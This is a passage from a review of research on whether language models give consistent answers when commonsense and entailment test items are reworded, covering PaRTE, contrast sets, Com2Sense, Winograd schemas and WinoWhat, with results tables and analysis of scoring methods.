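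The true share of error due to wording is probably a little higher. The formula for $P_C$ assumes that $\theta$ is a model's accuracy on all possible wordings, but the researchers had only about eight per problem. If they squared the accuracy on those eight, as their formula suggests, $P_C$ includes a one-in-eight chance of drawing the same wording twice, which always counts as agreement. Counting only pairs of different wordings would lower RoBERTa's $P_C$ to about 89% and raise that share to about 43%.

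RoBERTa was more accurate and more consistent than the newer DeBERTa-v3 on three of the four parts, although DeBERTa-v3 had done better on all four original full tests. Choosing the problems by RoBERTa's confidence may have affected the comparison, so the scores are weak evidence that DeBERTa-v3 was more sensitive to wording.

#### Perfect consistency at near-chance accuracy

On the abductive problems, the bag-of-words model and the BiLSTM both had a $P_C$ of 100%, with accuracies of 52.4% and 51.6%. Each model probably always picked the option in the same position. A model that does this gives the same answer however a problem is worded, so it is right on every wording of about half the problems and wrong on every wording of the others.

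GPT-3 Curie may have been doing something similar to a lesser degree. Its $P_C$ of 90.9% on the social norms was close to RoBERTa's 91.9%, and Srikanth and colleagues call its consistency competitive. But it was right only 53% of the time, and a model that nearly always answers "weakens" would get similar scores.

The share of variance due to wording doesn't solve this problem. On the SNLI part, it was 38% for both the bag-of-words model and RoBERTa, and only 24% for Curie. A consistency score is informative only if the model's accuracy is well above chance.

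#### What makes a model more consistent

Srikanth and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa on different amounts of text, from 1 million to about 30 billion tokens, and fine-tuned them all on the same examples. Accuracy and $P_C$ both rose with more pretraining. The share of variance due to wording fell quickly up to 100 million tokens and changed little after that, so most of the later rise in $P_C$ accompanied higher accuracy.

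Fine-tuning on more examples raised accuracy but lowered $P_C$. Models fine-tuned on 5% or less of the examples gave the same answer to everything, so they were about 50% accurate and highly consistent. The drop in $P_C$ probably does not mean that fine-tuning damaged the models' understanding, since they did not need to understand the problems to give the same answer every time.

Clues that writers leave in a dataset may also cause inconsistency. If a model relies on a word such as "not", a rewording without that word could change its answer. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the new facts alone, without the premises or conclusions. The problems that this model got right in their original wording probably contained clues.

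On the SNLI part, the full RoBERTa model had a $P_C$ of 91.4% on the problems with likely clues and 84.0% on the others. If clues were the main cause of inconsistency, the problems without them should have had the higher $P_C$. On the other two defeasible parts, the two groups differed by less than three points. RoBERTa was therefore sensitive to wording even on problems without obvious clues.

Measured consistency also depends on whether people or programs write the rewordings. The researchers had two programs, one of them a version of GPT-3, reword the same problems without seeing the context, and kept 7,295 valid results. RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human rewordings in three of the four parts. The human versions differed more from the originals in words and grammar. The exception was the social norms part, where the problems have no premise and so give writers less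 context to draw on. A test that uses only automatic rewordings may therefore make a model look more consistent than it would be on human ones.

### PaRTE: changed answers behind a steady score

Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, measured consistency on an older entailment task, in which a model decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis likely to be true. In one item, the premise is that security for a G8 summit "is expected to top $150 million", and the hypothesis is that it will probably cost more than $150 million.

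The PaRTE dataset has 1,126 pairs of original and reworded items. To build it, researchers used a program to produce 14,400 reworded premises and hypotheses. They removed those that shared too many words with the originals, which left 2,449. Crowd workers approved 1,350 of these as grammatical and similar in meaning. The researchers then matched these with the original items and discarded 52 items in which a small change of meaning could have altered the answer.

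Even some of the approved rewordings are not equivalent to the originals. In the summit example, "is expected to top" became "will top", which makes the premise more certain. The answer stays the same because the hypothesis is only that the spending is probable.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewordings | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0% | 54.7% | 15.3% |
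| BiLSTM | 51.6% | 51.2% | 16.7% |
| BERT (2018) | 72.1% | 72.6% | 9.5% |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 83.8% | 82.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 80.9% | 79.1% | 10.1% |

BERT's accuracy rose slightly after rewording, although about one in ten of its answers changed. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 1.2 points because its changes mostly cancelled out, with about 4.6% of all items going from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right. RoBERTa changed its answer on 5.5% of the items it had originally answered correctly and 20.9% of those it had answered incorrectly. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found similar cancelling in newer models, including one whose accuracy did not change at all.

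Verma and colleagues therefore use the share of changed answers as their main result. With two possible answers, stability is 100% minus this share, so RoBERTa, which changed 8.0% of its answers, has a stability of 92.0%. GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT but changed its answers slightly more often, which again suggests that accuracy and consistency can vary separately.

The transformers changed their answers more often when both the premise and the hypothesis were reworded than when only one was. For RoBERTa, the difference was 4.8 points. Most PaRTE items have only one reworded sentence, and a program wrote all the rewordings, so the overall rates probably understate how often the models would change their answers if different people wrote the items from scratch.

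### Contrast sets: small edits that change the answer

A model that ignores what a sentence says will pass any test of rewordings that keep the answer the same. To catch such a model, testers need edits that should change its answer. RICA's sets combine both kinds of edit, so a model that always answers "more" gets only half of each set right.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, created contrast sets for ten existing datasets. A contrast set consists of slightly edited versions of one test item, usually with a different correct answer. The edits are small so that most of the original wording, including any clues its writer left, remains when the answer changes.

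One of the datasets, MC-TACO, tests common sense about time. In one item, Tom is "a dissolute alcoholic", and the model judges whether "every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. In the edited version, Tom "keeps very healthy habits", and the same answer is no longer likely.

Experts, usually the people who had made the original dataset, wrote the edits. They didn't consult a model while writing, because that would have tailored the edits to one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours.

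Gardner and colleagues measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. This measure extends pair accuracy to sets of any size. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited items | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (positive or negative film reviews) | BERT (2018) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
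| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | RoBERTa (2019) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| ROPES (applying a described effect to a new situation) | RoBERTa (2019) | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | RoBERTa (2019) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

The last column isn't directly comparable between datasets, because larger sets are harder to get completely right. IMDb has one edited version per original, while BoolQ has nearly five. If RoBERTa's errors on BoolQ were independent, it would get about 17% of the sets completely right. It got 59%, so its errors were concentrated in certain sets, much as model A's errors all fall on the same problems.

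The edited items might be harder than the originals. To check, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using only people who hadn't written the edits. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items. On ROPES, their score fell from 76.0% to 73.0%, while RoBERTa's fell by 15 points, so extra difficulty can explain only a small part of RoBERTa's drop.

The clearest case of relying on surface patterns came from grammar rather than common sense. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes the talks. In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. A program that analyses sentence structure got both sentences in such pairs right only 17.3% of the time, although it scored above 95% on a standard test. With two plausible analyses to choose from, a score this low means the program rarely changed its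 analysis when the end of the sentence changed. It seems to have decided from the words before "with".

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none. The editors write only a few of the huge number of possible variations, and a model may fail on the others.

### Com2Sense: statements in true and false pairs

*COM2SENSE* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2021) is a commonsense test made up of about 4,000 pairs of statements. The statements in each pair differ by a few words, and one is true and the other false. For example, it is true that a mop would be better than a broom for cleaning up milk dropped on the floor, but the statement becomes false if "milk" is changed to "cereal". In another pair, someone with no savings and a monthly income of $1,500 can afford a rent of $500 but not one of $3,000.

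A model judges each statement separately as true or false. The researchers fine-tuned the models on 804 pairs and tested them on another 2,779. For the human score, workers judged 200 statements from 100 pairs, shuffled so that the two statements in a pair were not side by side. The researchers took the majority of three answers.

The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which both statements received the same label, calculated from the published scores as $s=2(a-b)$.

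| Model | Single statements | Pair accuracy | Same label for both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% |
| BERT-base (2018) | 51.8% | 12.9% | 78% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 59.4% | 33.3% | 52% |
| DeBERTa-large (2020) | 63.5% | 45.3% | 36% |
| UnifiedQA-3B (2020) | 71.3% | 51.3% | 40% |
| People | 96.5% | 95.0% | 3% |

BERT scored slightly above chance on single statements but only half the chance level on pairs. It gave both statements in a pair the same label 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so its answers seem to have depended mostly on the words that the two statements share. UnifiedQA-3B, a much larger model trained on many question-answering datasets, got 71% of the statements right but still gave both statements the same label in 40% of pairs.

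These scores exaggerate the models' weaknesses to some extent. The workers who wrote the statements could see how a RoBERTa model answered, and they earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it. The researchers then kept only the pairs in which at least one statement had fooled the model. This practice, which Gardner and colleagues avoided, makes the test especially hard for RoBERTa and possibly for similar models. The gap between models and people might be smaller on statements written without this feedback.

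Showing a model both statements together makes the task easier. When Singh and colleagues had DeBERTa-large pick the true statement from each pair, it was right 70.6% of the time, compared with a pair accuracy of 45.3% when it classified the statements separately. To pick correctly, the model only has to score the true statement as more plausible than the other, so it can succeed even on pairs where it would label both statements true or both false.

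Pair accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of training examples. DeBERTa-large reached 40.5% after training on 400 complete pairs (800 statements), but only 19.0%, which is below chance, after training on one statement from each of 800 pairs. Training on both statements in a pair probably made the model more sensitive to the words that differ between them.

Pair accuracy loses much of its value if a system can use information about which statements are twins. *Advancing Transformers' Capabilities in Commonsense Reasoning* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2023) reported a pair accuracy of 83.7% on Com2Sense for a system that combined eight models. When the best model gave both twins the same label, the system moved to the next one, and if none of the eight separated the twins, it assigned opposite labels at random.

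If a system gives the two statements in every pair opposite labels, it gets both right or both wrong, so its pair accuracy equals its accuracy on single statements. Random guessing would then score 50% on pairs instead of 25%. In an earlier version of the system, random assignment changed the labels of 371 pairs, which the researchers estimate added 6.65 points on average. Before they added this step and a training method that pushes twins apart, their model had a pair accuracy of 66.7%. That lower figure is fairer to compare with the human 95%, because the people judged each statement without knowing which one was its twin.

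## What rewording does to performance on Winograd sentences

Researchers have reworded the sentences of the Winograd Schema Challenge by swapping the people in them, changing names, tense and grammar, and moving the gap that a model has to fill. Most models did worse on the new versions. Part of the drop came from the models' dependence on wording, and part probably came from how testers turned the models' probabilities into answers.

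### How a Winograd schema works

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010. He based it on an example from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", readers take "they" to mean the demonstrators, because a council has reason to refuse a permit to people who advocate violence.

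*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* lists six conditions for a good schema:

1. The two sentences are the same except for one or two words, such as "feared" and "advocated". Researchers call these the special words.
2. Each sentence has two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. A reader who sees one of the sentences alone naturally picks one noun, and a reader who sees the other picks the other noun.
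4. The meanings of the nouns don't rule out one of the answers. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills "because they were pregnant" fails this condition, since pills can't be pregnant.
5. Word frequencies don't give the answer away, as "fast" does in the example of the race car and the school bus.
6. Both sentences sound natural, ideally so natural that a reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

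Pairing the sentences protects the test against simple shortcuts, because a model that relies on a clue that doesn't depend on the special word will choose the same noun in both sentences and get one wrong.

Few sentences meet all six conditions. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three schemas an hour, and most studies use a set of only 273 sentences. A small grammatical change can also break a schema. If the first example begins "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council", readers generally take "they" to mean the demonstrators, even though the special word is still "feared". Anyone who rewords these sentences therefore needs to check with people that the answer is the same.

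### Turning probabilities into a choice

The challenge ran as a competition once, in 2016, and the best of the six entries scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018) then showed that a language model could do better with no training on the task. Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and had the model compare the two sentences.

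Let $a$ be the text before the pronoun, $c$ the noun that replaces it and $b$ the text after it. Trinh and Le tried two scores:

$$\text{full}(c)=P(a)\,P(c\mid a)\,P(b\mid a,c)\qquad\qquad \text{partial}(c)=P(b\mid a,c)$$

For "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", partial scoring compares the probability of "is too big" after "because the trophy" with its probability after "because the suitcase". Full scoring also counts the probability of the noun. The words before the noun are the same in both versions, so their probability, $P(a)$, does not affect the comparison.

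Partial scoring usually worked better. Trinh and Le's main word-level model scored 56.4% with it on the 273 sentences and 53.8% with full scoring. In the sentences that only partial scoring got right, they found that full scoring went wrong mainly at the noun, before the model had reached the words that decide the answer. In one of these sentences, Paul tried to call George, "but he wasn't available". Full scoring chose Paul and partial scoring chose George. A combination of 14 models reached 63.7%, above the previous best of 52.8%.

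### Associated words and swapped names

Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, asked how much of this progress came from word association. They showed three people only the two nouns and the clause with the pronoun. For one sentence, the nouns were "the tree" and "the roof", and the clause was about getting "it" repaired. People repair roofs, so a reader can choose "the roof" without knowing that the tree fell through it in a storm. The three agreed that 37 of the 273 sentences were associative in this way.

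With partial scoring, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 (2019) scored 92% on the associative sentences and 66% on the others. The combination of 14 models scored 84% and 61%. Associative sentences are a small part of the test, so the scores on the other sentences were only three to four points below the overall scores of 69% and 64%.

The researchers also swapped the two nouns in the 131 sentences that still made sense afterwards. In one sentence, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she saw that she was open, and the question is who saw. Swapping the names changes the answer from Emma to Janie. A model that favours one of the names will give the same answer both times.

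The last column of the table is calculated from the other three. A model that changes its answer after the swap is right both times or wrong both times, while one that keeps its answer is right exactly once.

| Model and scoring | Original order | Names swapped | Changed its answer, as it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 14 models combined (2018) | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 31% |
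| GPT-2 117M (2019), full | 54.2% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 18% |
| GPT-2 117M (2019), partial | 59.5% | 52.7% | 48.9% | 31% |
| GPT-2 774M (2019), full | 62.6% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 31% |
| GPT-2 774M (2019), partial | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 47% |

With full scoring, the small GPT-2 chose the same name before and after the swap in 73% of cases, which its unchanged accuracy of 54.2% does not reveal. Full scoring encourages this because it includes the probability of the name, so a common name has an advantage wherever it appears. With partial scoring, the same model changed its answer nearly twice as often on the same sentences.

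Trichelair and colleagues also tested a rule-based program that searches the web for evidence and ignores the names, as a good reasoner would. Its expected consistency was 90%, far above GPT-2's, but its expected accuracy was only 59% because it usually lacked the information to choose between the names.

### Counting a schema only when both twins are right

By 2019, a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande, the large crowd-written collection, had reached 90% on the original challenge. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retrained this model and measured its pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only when the model gets both twins right. Under this measure, its score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

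The model got both sentences right in 108 of the 136 pairs and only one right in the other 28. In each of those 28 pairs, it chose the same noun for both sentences. This is only weak evidence that it ignored the special word in those pairs, because errors this rare would seldom fall on both sentences of a pair by chance.

On the twins in WinoGrande's validation set, the model got 71.5% of individual sentences right, and both sentences right in 58.5% of pairs. It scored 78.3% on the whole set, so it scored about 84% on the sentences without a twin. Elazar and colleagues suspect that those sentences contain clues.

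To look for clues that give away the answer, researchers removed parts of the sentences and had RoBERTa choose between the two nouns as before. One version left out the nouns, as in "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another kept only the clause with the pronoun. On the original Winograd challenge, RoBERTa got both sentences right in 40% of pairs in the first version and 34% in the second, compared with 25% for guessing. On WinoGrande, it got 31% and 22%. It solved the trophy schema in both versions, perhaps because this famous example appears on so many web pages that RoBERTa had memorised it.

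#### Testing the models before fine-tuning

Elazar and colleagues also tested what the models had learned in pretraining. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the special word, so the models had to complete "the trophy is too ___" with "large" or "small".

| Model, zero-shot | Original challenge, pairs right | Without associative sentences | WinoGrande, pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
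| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| BERT-large (2018) | 23.9% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 47.8% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2019) | 57.6% | 54.8% | 20.8% |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models perform at chance and that their later success comes from fine-tuning. The WinoGrande column supports this, but ALBERT got more than half of the original pairs right even without the associative sentences. Elazar and colleagues discount those scores because the original challenge contains clues, but their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored only 25% to 34% on the same kind of sentence from the clues alone. Memorised sentences could explain some of the difference. WinoGrande is also unusually hard for these models, because its creators used RoBERTa to filter out the questions that were easiest to predict.

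Their broader objection is that a large training set can teach the facts the test requires. One WinoGrande training item depends on steel being harder than wood, and one of the original sentences is about a ball that crashes through a table because "it was made of steel". A model could learn this fact from the training item without learning anything about styrofoam. In their experiments, most additional training data brought only small gains, as one would expect if models were learning facts one by one. ALBERT, however, improved sharply after only 500 examples. The researchers accept that it may have already learned many of the facts and used those examples to learn how to apply them.

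### Seven rewordings, tested on models and people

Abdou and colleagues made the most systematic set of rewordings and also tested people on them. They applied seven changes to each sentence wherever possible, without changing the correct referent. The table shows the changes applied to the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The percentages are stability scores.

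| Rewording | Example | Sentences | People | BERT (2018) | RoBERTa (2019) | RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Sid is explaining | 281 | 96.7% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Number | Sid and Johnny; Mark and Andrew | 253 | 94.9% | 69.2% | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Gender | Lucy; Emma | 155 | 92.9% | 88.4% | 61.3% | 97.4% |
| Active or passive | The theory was explained by Sid | 220 | 91.2% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
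| Relative clause | Sid, which we had seen on the panel | 283 | 91.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 92.2% |
| Adverb | Sid diligently explained | 283 | 96.1% | 91.9% | 89.8% | 94.7% |
| Names or synonyms | John; Jad | 285 | 96.1% | 68.4% | 68.8% | 96.1% |
| Average | | | 94.3% | 81.4% | 79.3% | 95.2% |

The paper reports a dataset of 2,330 examples, but these counts add up to 1,760 reworded sentences, or 2,045 with the 285 originals.

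Three native English speakers in the United States answered each sentence online, and the researchers took the majority answer. All three agreed on about 82% of sentences. The majority was wrong on 99 of the reworded ones, so three linguistics graduate students answered those 99. They found 10 too ambiguous to answer, got 67 right and got 22 wrong.

Rewording therefore left nearly all the sentences solvable. The main exceptions were sentences with an inserted relative clause, which accounted for half of the students' 22 errors. Some of these clauses are awkward. In the full version of the example above, the clause says that "we" had seen Sid on a discussion panel with Chris. It uses "which" for a person and adds a third man who could be "he".

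#### Why people lost more accuracy but changed fewer answers

People got 97.9% of the original sentences right, and rewording lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points. BERT got 61.8% right and lost 1.3 points. But rewording changed BERT's answers more often than people's, who gave the same answer before and after rewording 94% of the time, compared with 81% for BERT.

Both can be true because, as in the PaRTE tests, changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Let $x$ be the share of sentences that go from right to wrong and $y$ the share that go from wrong to right. With two possible answers, every change is one or the other, so

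$$x+y=1-S,\qquad x-y=\text{fall in accuracy}$$

where $S$ is stability. Putting in the averages gives these approximate figures:

| | Answers that changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.8 points |
| BERT | 18.6% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 1.3 points |

After rewording, BERT got wrong about 16% of the sentences it had originally answered correctly, compared with about 5% for people. BERT's overall accuracy fell only slightly, because it had many wrong answers to begin with, and enough of them became right to nearly offset the losses. People had got only about 2% of the originals wrong, so almost any change in their answers was for the worse.

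Even BERT's 81% overstates its understanding, because a preference for one position in the sentence can keep an answer stable through many rewordings. Abdou and colleagues hid the special word, so nothing in the sentence decided between the two nouns. In the sentences whose nouns could be swapped, BERT chose the second noun 67% of the time before the swap and 70% of the time after it, when the other noun came second.

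BERT also had strong preferences in particular schemas. In one, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd and spots her quickly, because "she" always has good luck in one version and because "she" always wears a red turban in the other. BERT strongly favoured Alice in both, so the luck sentence was among its most confident right answers and the turban sentence among its most confident wrong ones.

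#### Changing the words and changing the grammar

People changed their answers most often when the researchers inserted a relative clause or switched between active and passive voice. Both changes make a sentence harder to read, and the passive can also change which noun a reader naturally connects with the pronoun, as the permit example shows.

The models had the most trouble with changes that seem trivial to people. New names or synonyms changed nearly a third of the answers from BERT and RoBERTa. Switching the gender of the names changed 39% of RoBERTa's answers, although it shouldn't matter whether Sid or Lucy explains a theory. BERT's answers were much more stable under this change, at 88%.

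The scoring method may have caused part of this. For these models, the researchers replaced the pronoun with one mask for each token in the candidate noun, then averaged the probabilities of the noun's tokens. The choice between "Sid" and "Mark" therefore depended on how readily the model predicts each name as well as on the sentence. Changing number, gender or names alters the scored words, while changing tense, grammar or adverbs mostly does not. The models were generally more stable under the second group of changes. Elazar and colleagues also criticise the method because, if one name has two tokens and the other has one, the number of masks reveals which name is being scored.

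The low scores for word-level changes reflect both a failure of inference and a preference for certain names. The preference alone doesn't explain them, because a system that had correctly identified who failed to convince whom would give that person's name a much higher probability, whatever the name was.

#### RoBERTa after fine-tuning

Abdou and colleagues found that fine-tuning RoBERTa on about 40,000 WinoGrande sentences raised its average stability from 79% to 95%, about the same as people's, and its accuracy on the reworded sentences from 64% to 88%. The fine-tuned model was also nearly as good as people at getting both sentences in a twin pair right, relative to its accuracy on single sentences.

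One reading is that RoBERTa had learned to connect pronouns with situations in any wording. Its results on unfamiliar grammar support this. The model was as stable as people on passive sentences and relative clauses, even though only about 5% of the WinoGrande sentences are in the passive and 6.5% contain relative clauses. About 2,500 training sentences were enough to put it far ahead of the version without fine-tuning, which suggests that it was drawing on knowledge it already had.

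The model may instead have learned what Winograd sentences look like. Crowd workers wrote the WinoGrande sentences to imitate the originals, and people can handle a changed name without practising on such imitations. The model was least stable on passives and relative clauses, and Abdou and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of those constructions in the training data. This is weak evidence for pattern matching, because people were also least stable on these two changes.

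Some of the improvement may also come from a change in scoring. The researchers scored the fine-tuned RoBERTa with a classifier that compares the two completed sentences, which avoids the problem with masks. They had also fine-tuned a BERT model on other data but still scored it with masks. Its stability when names were changed or words were replaced with synonyms rose from 68% to 86%, so training helped even without the change in scoring, but its average stability rose only from 81% to 85%.

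The fine-tuned RoBERTa also got 88% of the original sentences right, ten points below people, so its 95% stability includes many repeated mistakes. Abdou and colleagues leave open whether this kind of training is progress in reasoning.

### WinoWhat: every model did worse

In *WinoWhat* (2025), Gevers, De Marez and colleagues tested larger models on reworded sentences. They reworded the 1,267 sentences in WinoGrande's validation set so that the gap always comes at the end. They used five language models to generate rewordings, then chose the best one for each sentence and corrected 433 of these by hand. They left out 82 sentences that were flawed in the original.

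All the models scored lower on the reworded sentences. The table gives accuracy before and after rewording for seven of the models. The last two columns are for smaller samples of 100 sentences each, which the researchers used to look for contamination.

| Model | WinoGrande validation set | WinoGrande test sample | Winograd sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B (2022) | 69% → 58% | 71% → 52% | 82% → 58% |
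| Pythia 1B (2023) | 54% → 53% | 57% → 54% | 71% → 50% |
| Pythia 12B (2023) | 63% → 52% | 61% → 60% | 79% → 49% |
| LLaMA 1 65B (2023) | 77% → 67% | 79% → 69% | 91% → 68% |
| LLaMA 2 7B (2023) | 69% → 58% | 74% → 54% | 86% → 54% |
| LLaMA 2 70B (2023) | 78% → 70% | 79% → 70% | 88% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 74% → 68% | 73% → 64% | 86% → 58% |

The Pythia models improved with size only on the original wording. Their scores on the validation set rose from 54% for the smallest model to 63% for the largest, while their scores on the reworded version stayed at 52% or 53%, barely above chance. If the larger models were better at everyday inference, both scores should have risen.

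Stronger models did not follow this pattern. As LLaMA 2 grew from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, its score on the reworded sentences rose from 58% to 70%, and the drop caused by rewording shrank from 11 points to 8.

The largest Gemma 2 model's score on the original sentences looks unreliable. It scored 66%, below the 74% of a model a third of its size and far below the 83.7% that its developers reported. A fault in how the model was run could explain the low score.

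The quality check on the rewordings was also limited. Three people looked at 100 of them and all three accepted 85%, but they checked only whether the sentence was grammatical and whether the gap came at the end. A rewording could pass even if its answer was less certain than the original's.

#### Had the models seen the sentences before?

Memorisation could cause the same drop, because remembering an original sentence would not help a model with the reworded version. Gevers and colleagues checked for this in two ways.

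The researchers first searched the public training data of two model families for complete validation sentences. The Pile, which Pythia was trained on, contained none, yet the gap between the two wordings grew to 11 points in the largest Pythia model. RedPajama, the public dataset they used to check LLaMA 1, contained 22, mostly quoted in academic papers. The LLaMA 1 models did not do significantly better on these 22 than on the rest. With so few sentences, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect, and in one case the difference came close to significance (p = 0.054).

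The researchers then compared the Winograd and WinoGrande samples. The original Winograd sentences have been online for years, and RedPajama contains 58% of them. WinoGrande's creators never published the answers to its test set, so the researchers labelled that sample themselves. Rewording usually lowered accuracy much more on the Winograd sentences, as we would expect if the models had memorised them. But most models also lost accuracy on the WinoGrande sample, whose answers they are unlikely to have seen. With only 100 sentences in each sample, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Memorisation probably inflated scores on the original Winograd challenge, but it does not explain most of the drop on WinoGrande.

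#### Moving the gap changes what the score measures

A more likely explanation for part of the drop is that the researchers scored different words before and after rewording, as the trophy sentence illustrates.

In the original form, the gap is in the middle of the sentence, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because ___ is too big." The researchers fill the gap with each noun in turn and use partial scoring, which means they compare the probability of "is too big" after each noun and don't count the probability of the noun itself.

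A reworded version might be "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that is too big is ___." Nothing follows the gap, so the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to "the trophy" and "the suitcase" themselves. A noun that the model generally rates as more probable in that position now has an advantage.

Suppose that "is too big" has a probability of 0.006 after "the trophy" and 0.003 after "the suitcase". Partial scoring then favors the trophy by two to one. Suppose also that, when "is too big" is left out, the model is three times as likely to mention the suitcase as the trophy. If the tester scores the nouns themselves, this three-to-one preference outweighs the two-to-one evidence for the trophy, and the suitcase wins by three to two. The tester now marks the model's answer wrong, although the model connects "too big" with the trophy as strongly as before.

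Bayes' rule gives the general relation. For a model whose probabilities were perfectly coherent and which treated the two wordings as equivalent, the probability of noun $c$ at the end would be

$$P(c\mid a,b)=\frac{P(c\mid a)\,P(b\mid a,c)}{P(b\mid a)}$$

The denominator is the same for both nouns, and the numerator is Trinh and Le's full score, apart from the constant $P(a)$. So even for a model unaffected by rewording, the scoring would change from partial to, in effect, full.

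In earlier results on the original Winograd sentences, the larger GPT-2 scored 69.2% with partial scoring and 64.5% with full scoring, and the smaller one scored 61.5% and 55.7%. Trinh and Le's word-level model lost 2.6 points with the same change. The LLaMA 2, Gemma 2 and OPT models lost between 6 and 12 points in *WinoWhat*. The change in scoring could therefore account for a substantial part of that drop, though the models and sentences differ too much for a precise estimate.

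Gevers and colleagues consider the change in scoring an improvement. In their view, partial scoring can reward a continuation that merely sounds natural, while a gap at the end makes the model choose a noun with the whole context available. They suggest this difference may explain some of the drop. If they are right, the original scores were too high, but the comparison still can't show how much of the drop the new wording caused.

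Using full scoring on the original sentences would help to separate the two effects, and so would rewordings that leave the gap in the middle. Testers could also compare twin sentences by checking whether the model moves towards "suitcase" when "big" becomes "small", since a general preference for "suitcase" affects both twins equally.

### Characters who seem to fit the wrong answer

Han, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge*, changed the nouns to make word associations misleading. In their version of the sentence about the man who couldn't lift his son, a bodybuilder can't lift a frail senior "because he was so weak". "He" is the bodybuilder, since the senior's weakness wouldn't explain the failure, but "weak" goes naturally with "frail senior". When "heavy" replaces "weak", the answer is the senior, although "heavy" goes more naturally with the bodybuilder.

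| Model | Original: single / pair | Human-written reversals: single / pair | Model-written reversals: single / pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023), no example | 73.9% / 64.7% | 60.7% / 47.1% | 51.0% / 40.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024), no example | 85.9% / 80.9% | 53.9% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 28.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024), one example | 91.9% / 86.0% | 76.5% / 68.6% | 74.6% / 60.9% |

A model that followed these associations would get both twins wrong. Based on the scores in the table, GPT-4 Turbo got both wrong in 9% of the original pairs and 29% of the human-written reversals. Random guessing would get both wrong in 25% of pairs. The new nouns misled the model in some cases.

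One worked example almost doubled GPT-4 Turbo's pair accuracy on the human-written reversals, from 37% to 69%. The example was an ordinary schema about a fish eating a worm and contained no information about bodybuilders, so the model must already have had much of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it without the example.

The drop also overstates how often misleading nouns would cause errors in ordinary text, because Han and colleagues looked for nouns that made another language model, Flan-T5, answer wrongly. The new nouns change the situation as well as the wording, since a bodybuilder too weak to lift a frail person is surprising. People might hesitate over some of these sentences too, and the paper gives no human scores for comparison.

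Asking GPT-3.5 to describe the characters in general terms before answering raised its pair accuracy on the model-written reversals from 40% to 56%. The researchers also grouped five versions of each schema. Even with the descriptions, every answer was right in only 27% of the groups.

*EvoGrad* (2024) builds a dataset by making successive small edits to Winograd-style sentences, and measures how far the edits go before a model first fails. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) compares human and machine translations of WinoGrande. The human translation sometimes departs from the literal meaning to keep a schema working, for example by translating "cheap" with the Estonian word for "tacky".

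In the doctoral thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) concludes that current language models do well on standard tests of what words refer to but often fail when the context changes slightly. The thesis's prompting experiments include Llama 3.1 (2024), but its experiments on consistent judgements of plausibility come from a 2021 paper and use models based on RoBERTa, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

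## How large language models respond to rewording

Models released since 2025 answer most everyday questions correctly, but rewording still changes some of their answers. It is unclear how many, because in most large studies a language model wrote the rewordings, with little human checking that the right answer stayed the same. Researchers have mostly tested the strongest models of 2026 in other ways, such as by pairing a question with a slightly edited version. No study described here tested those models on many human-checked wordings of the same commonsense rule, the way RICA tested models from 2019.

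### The car wash question

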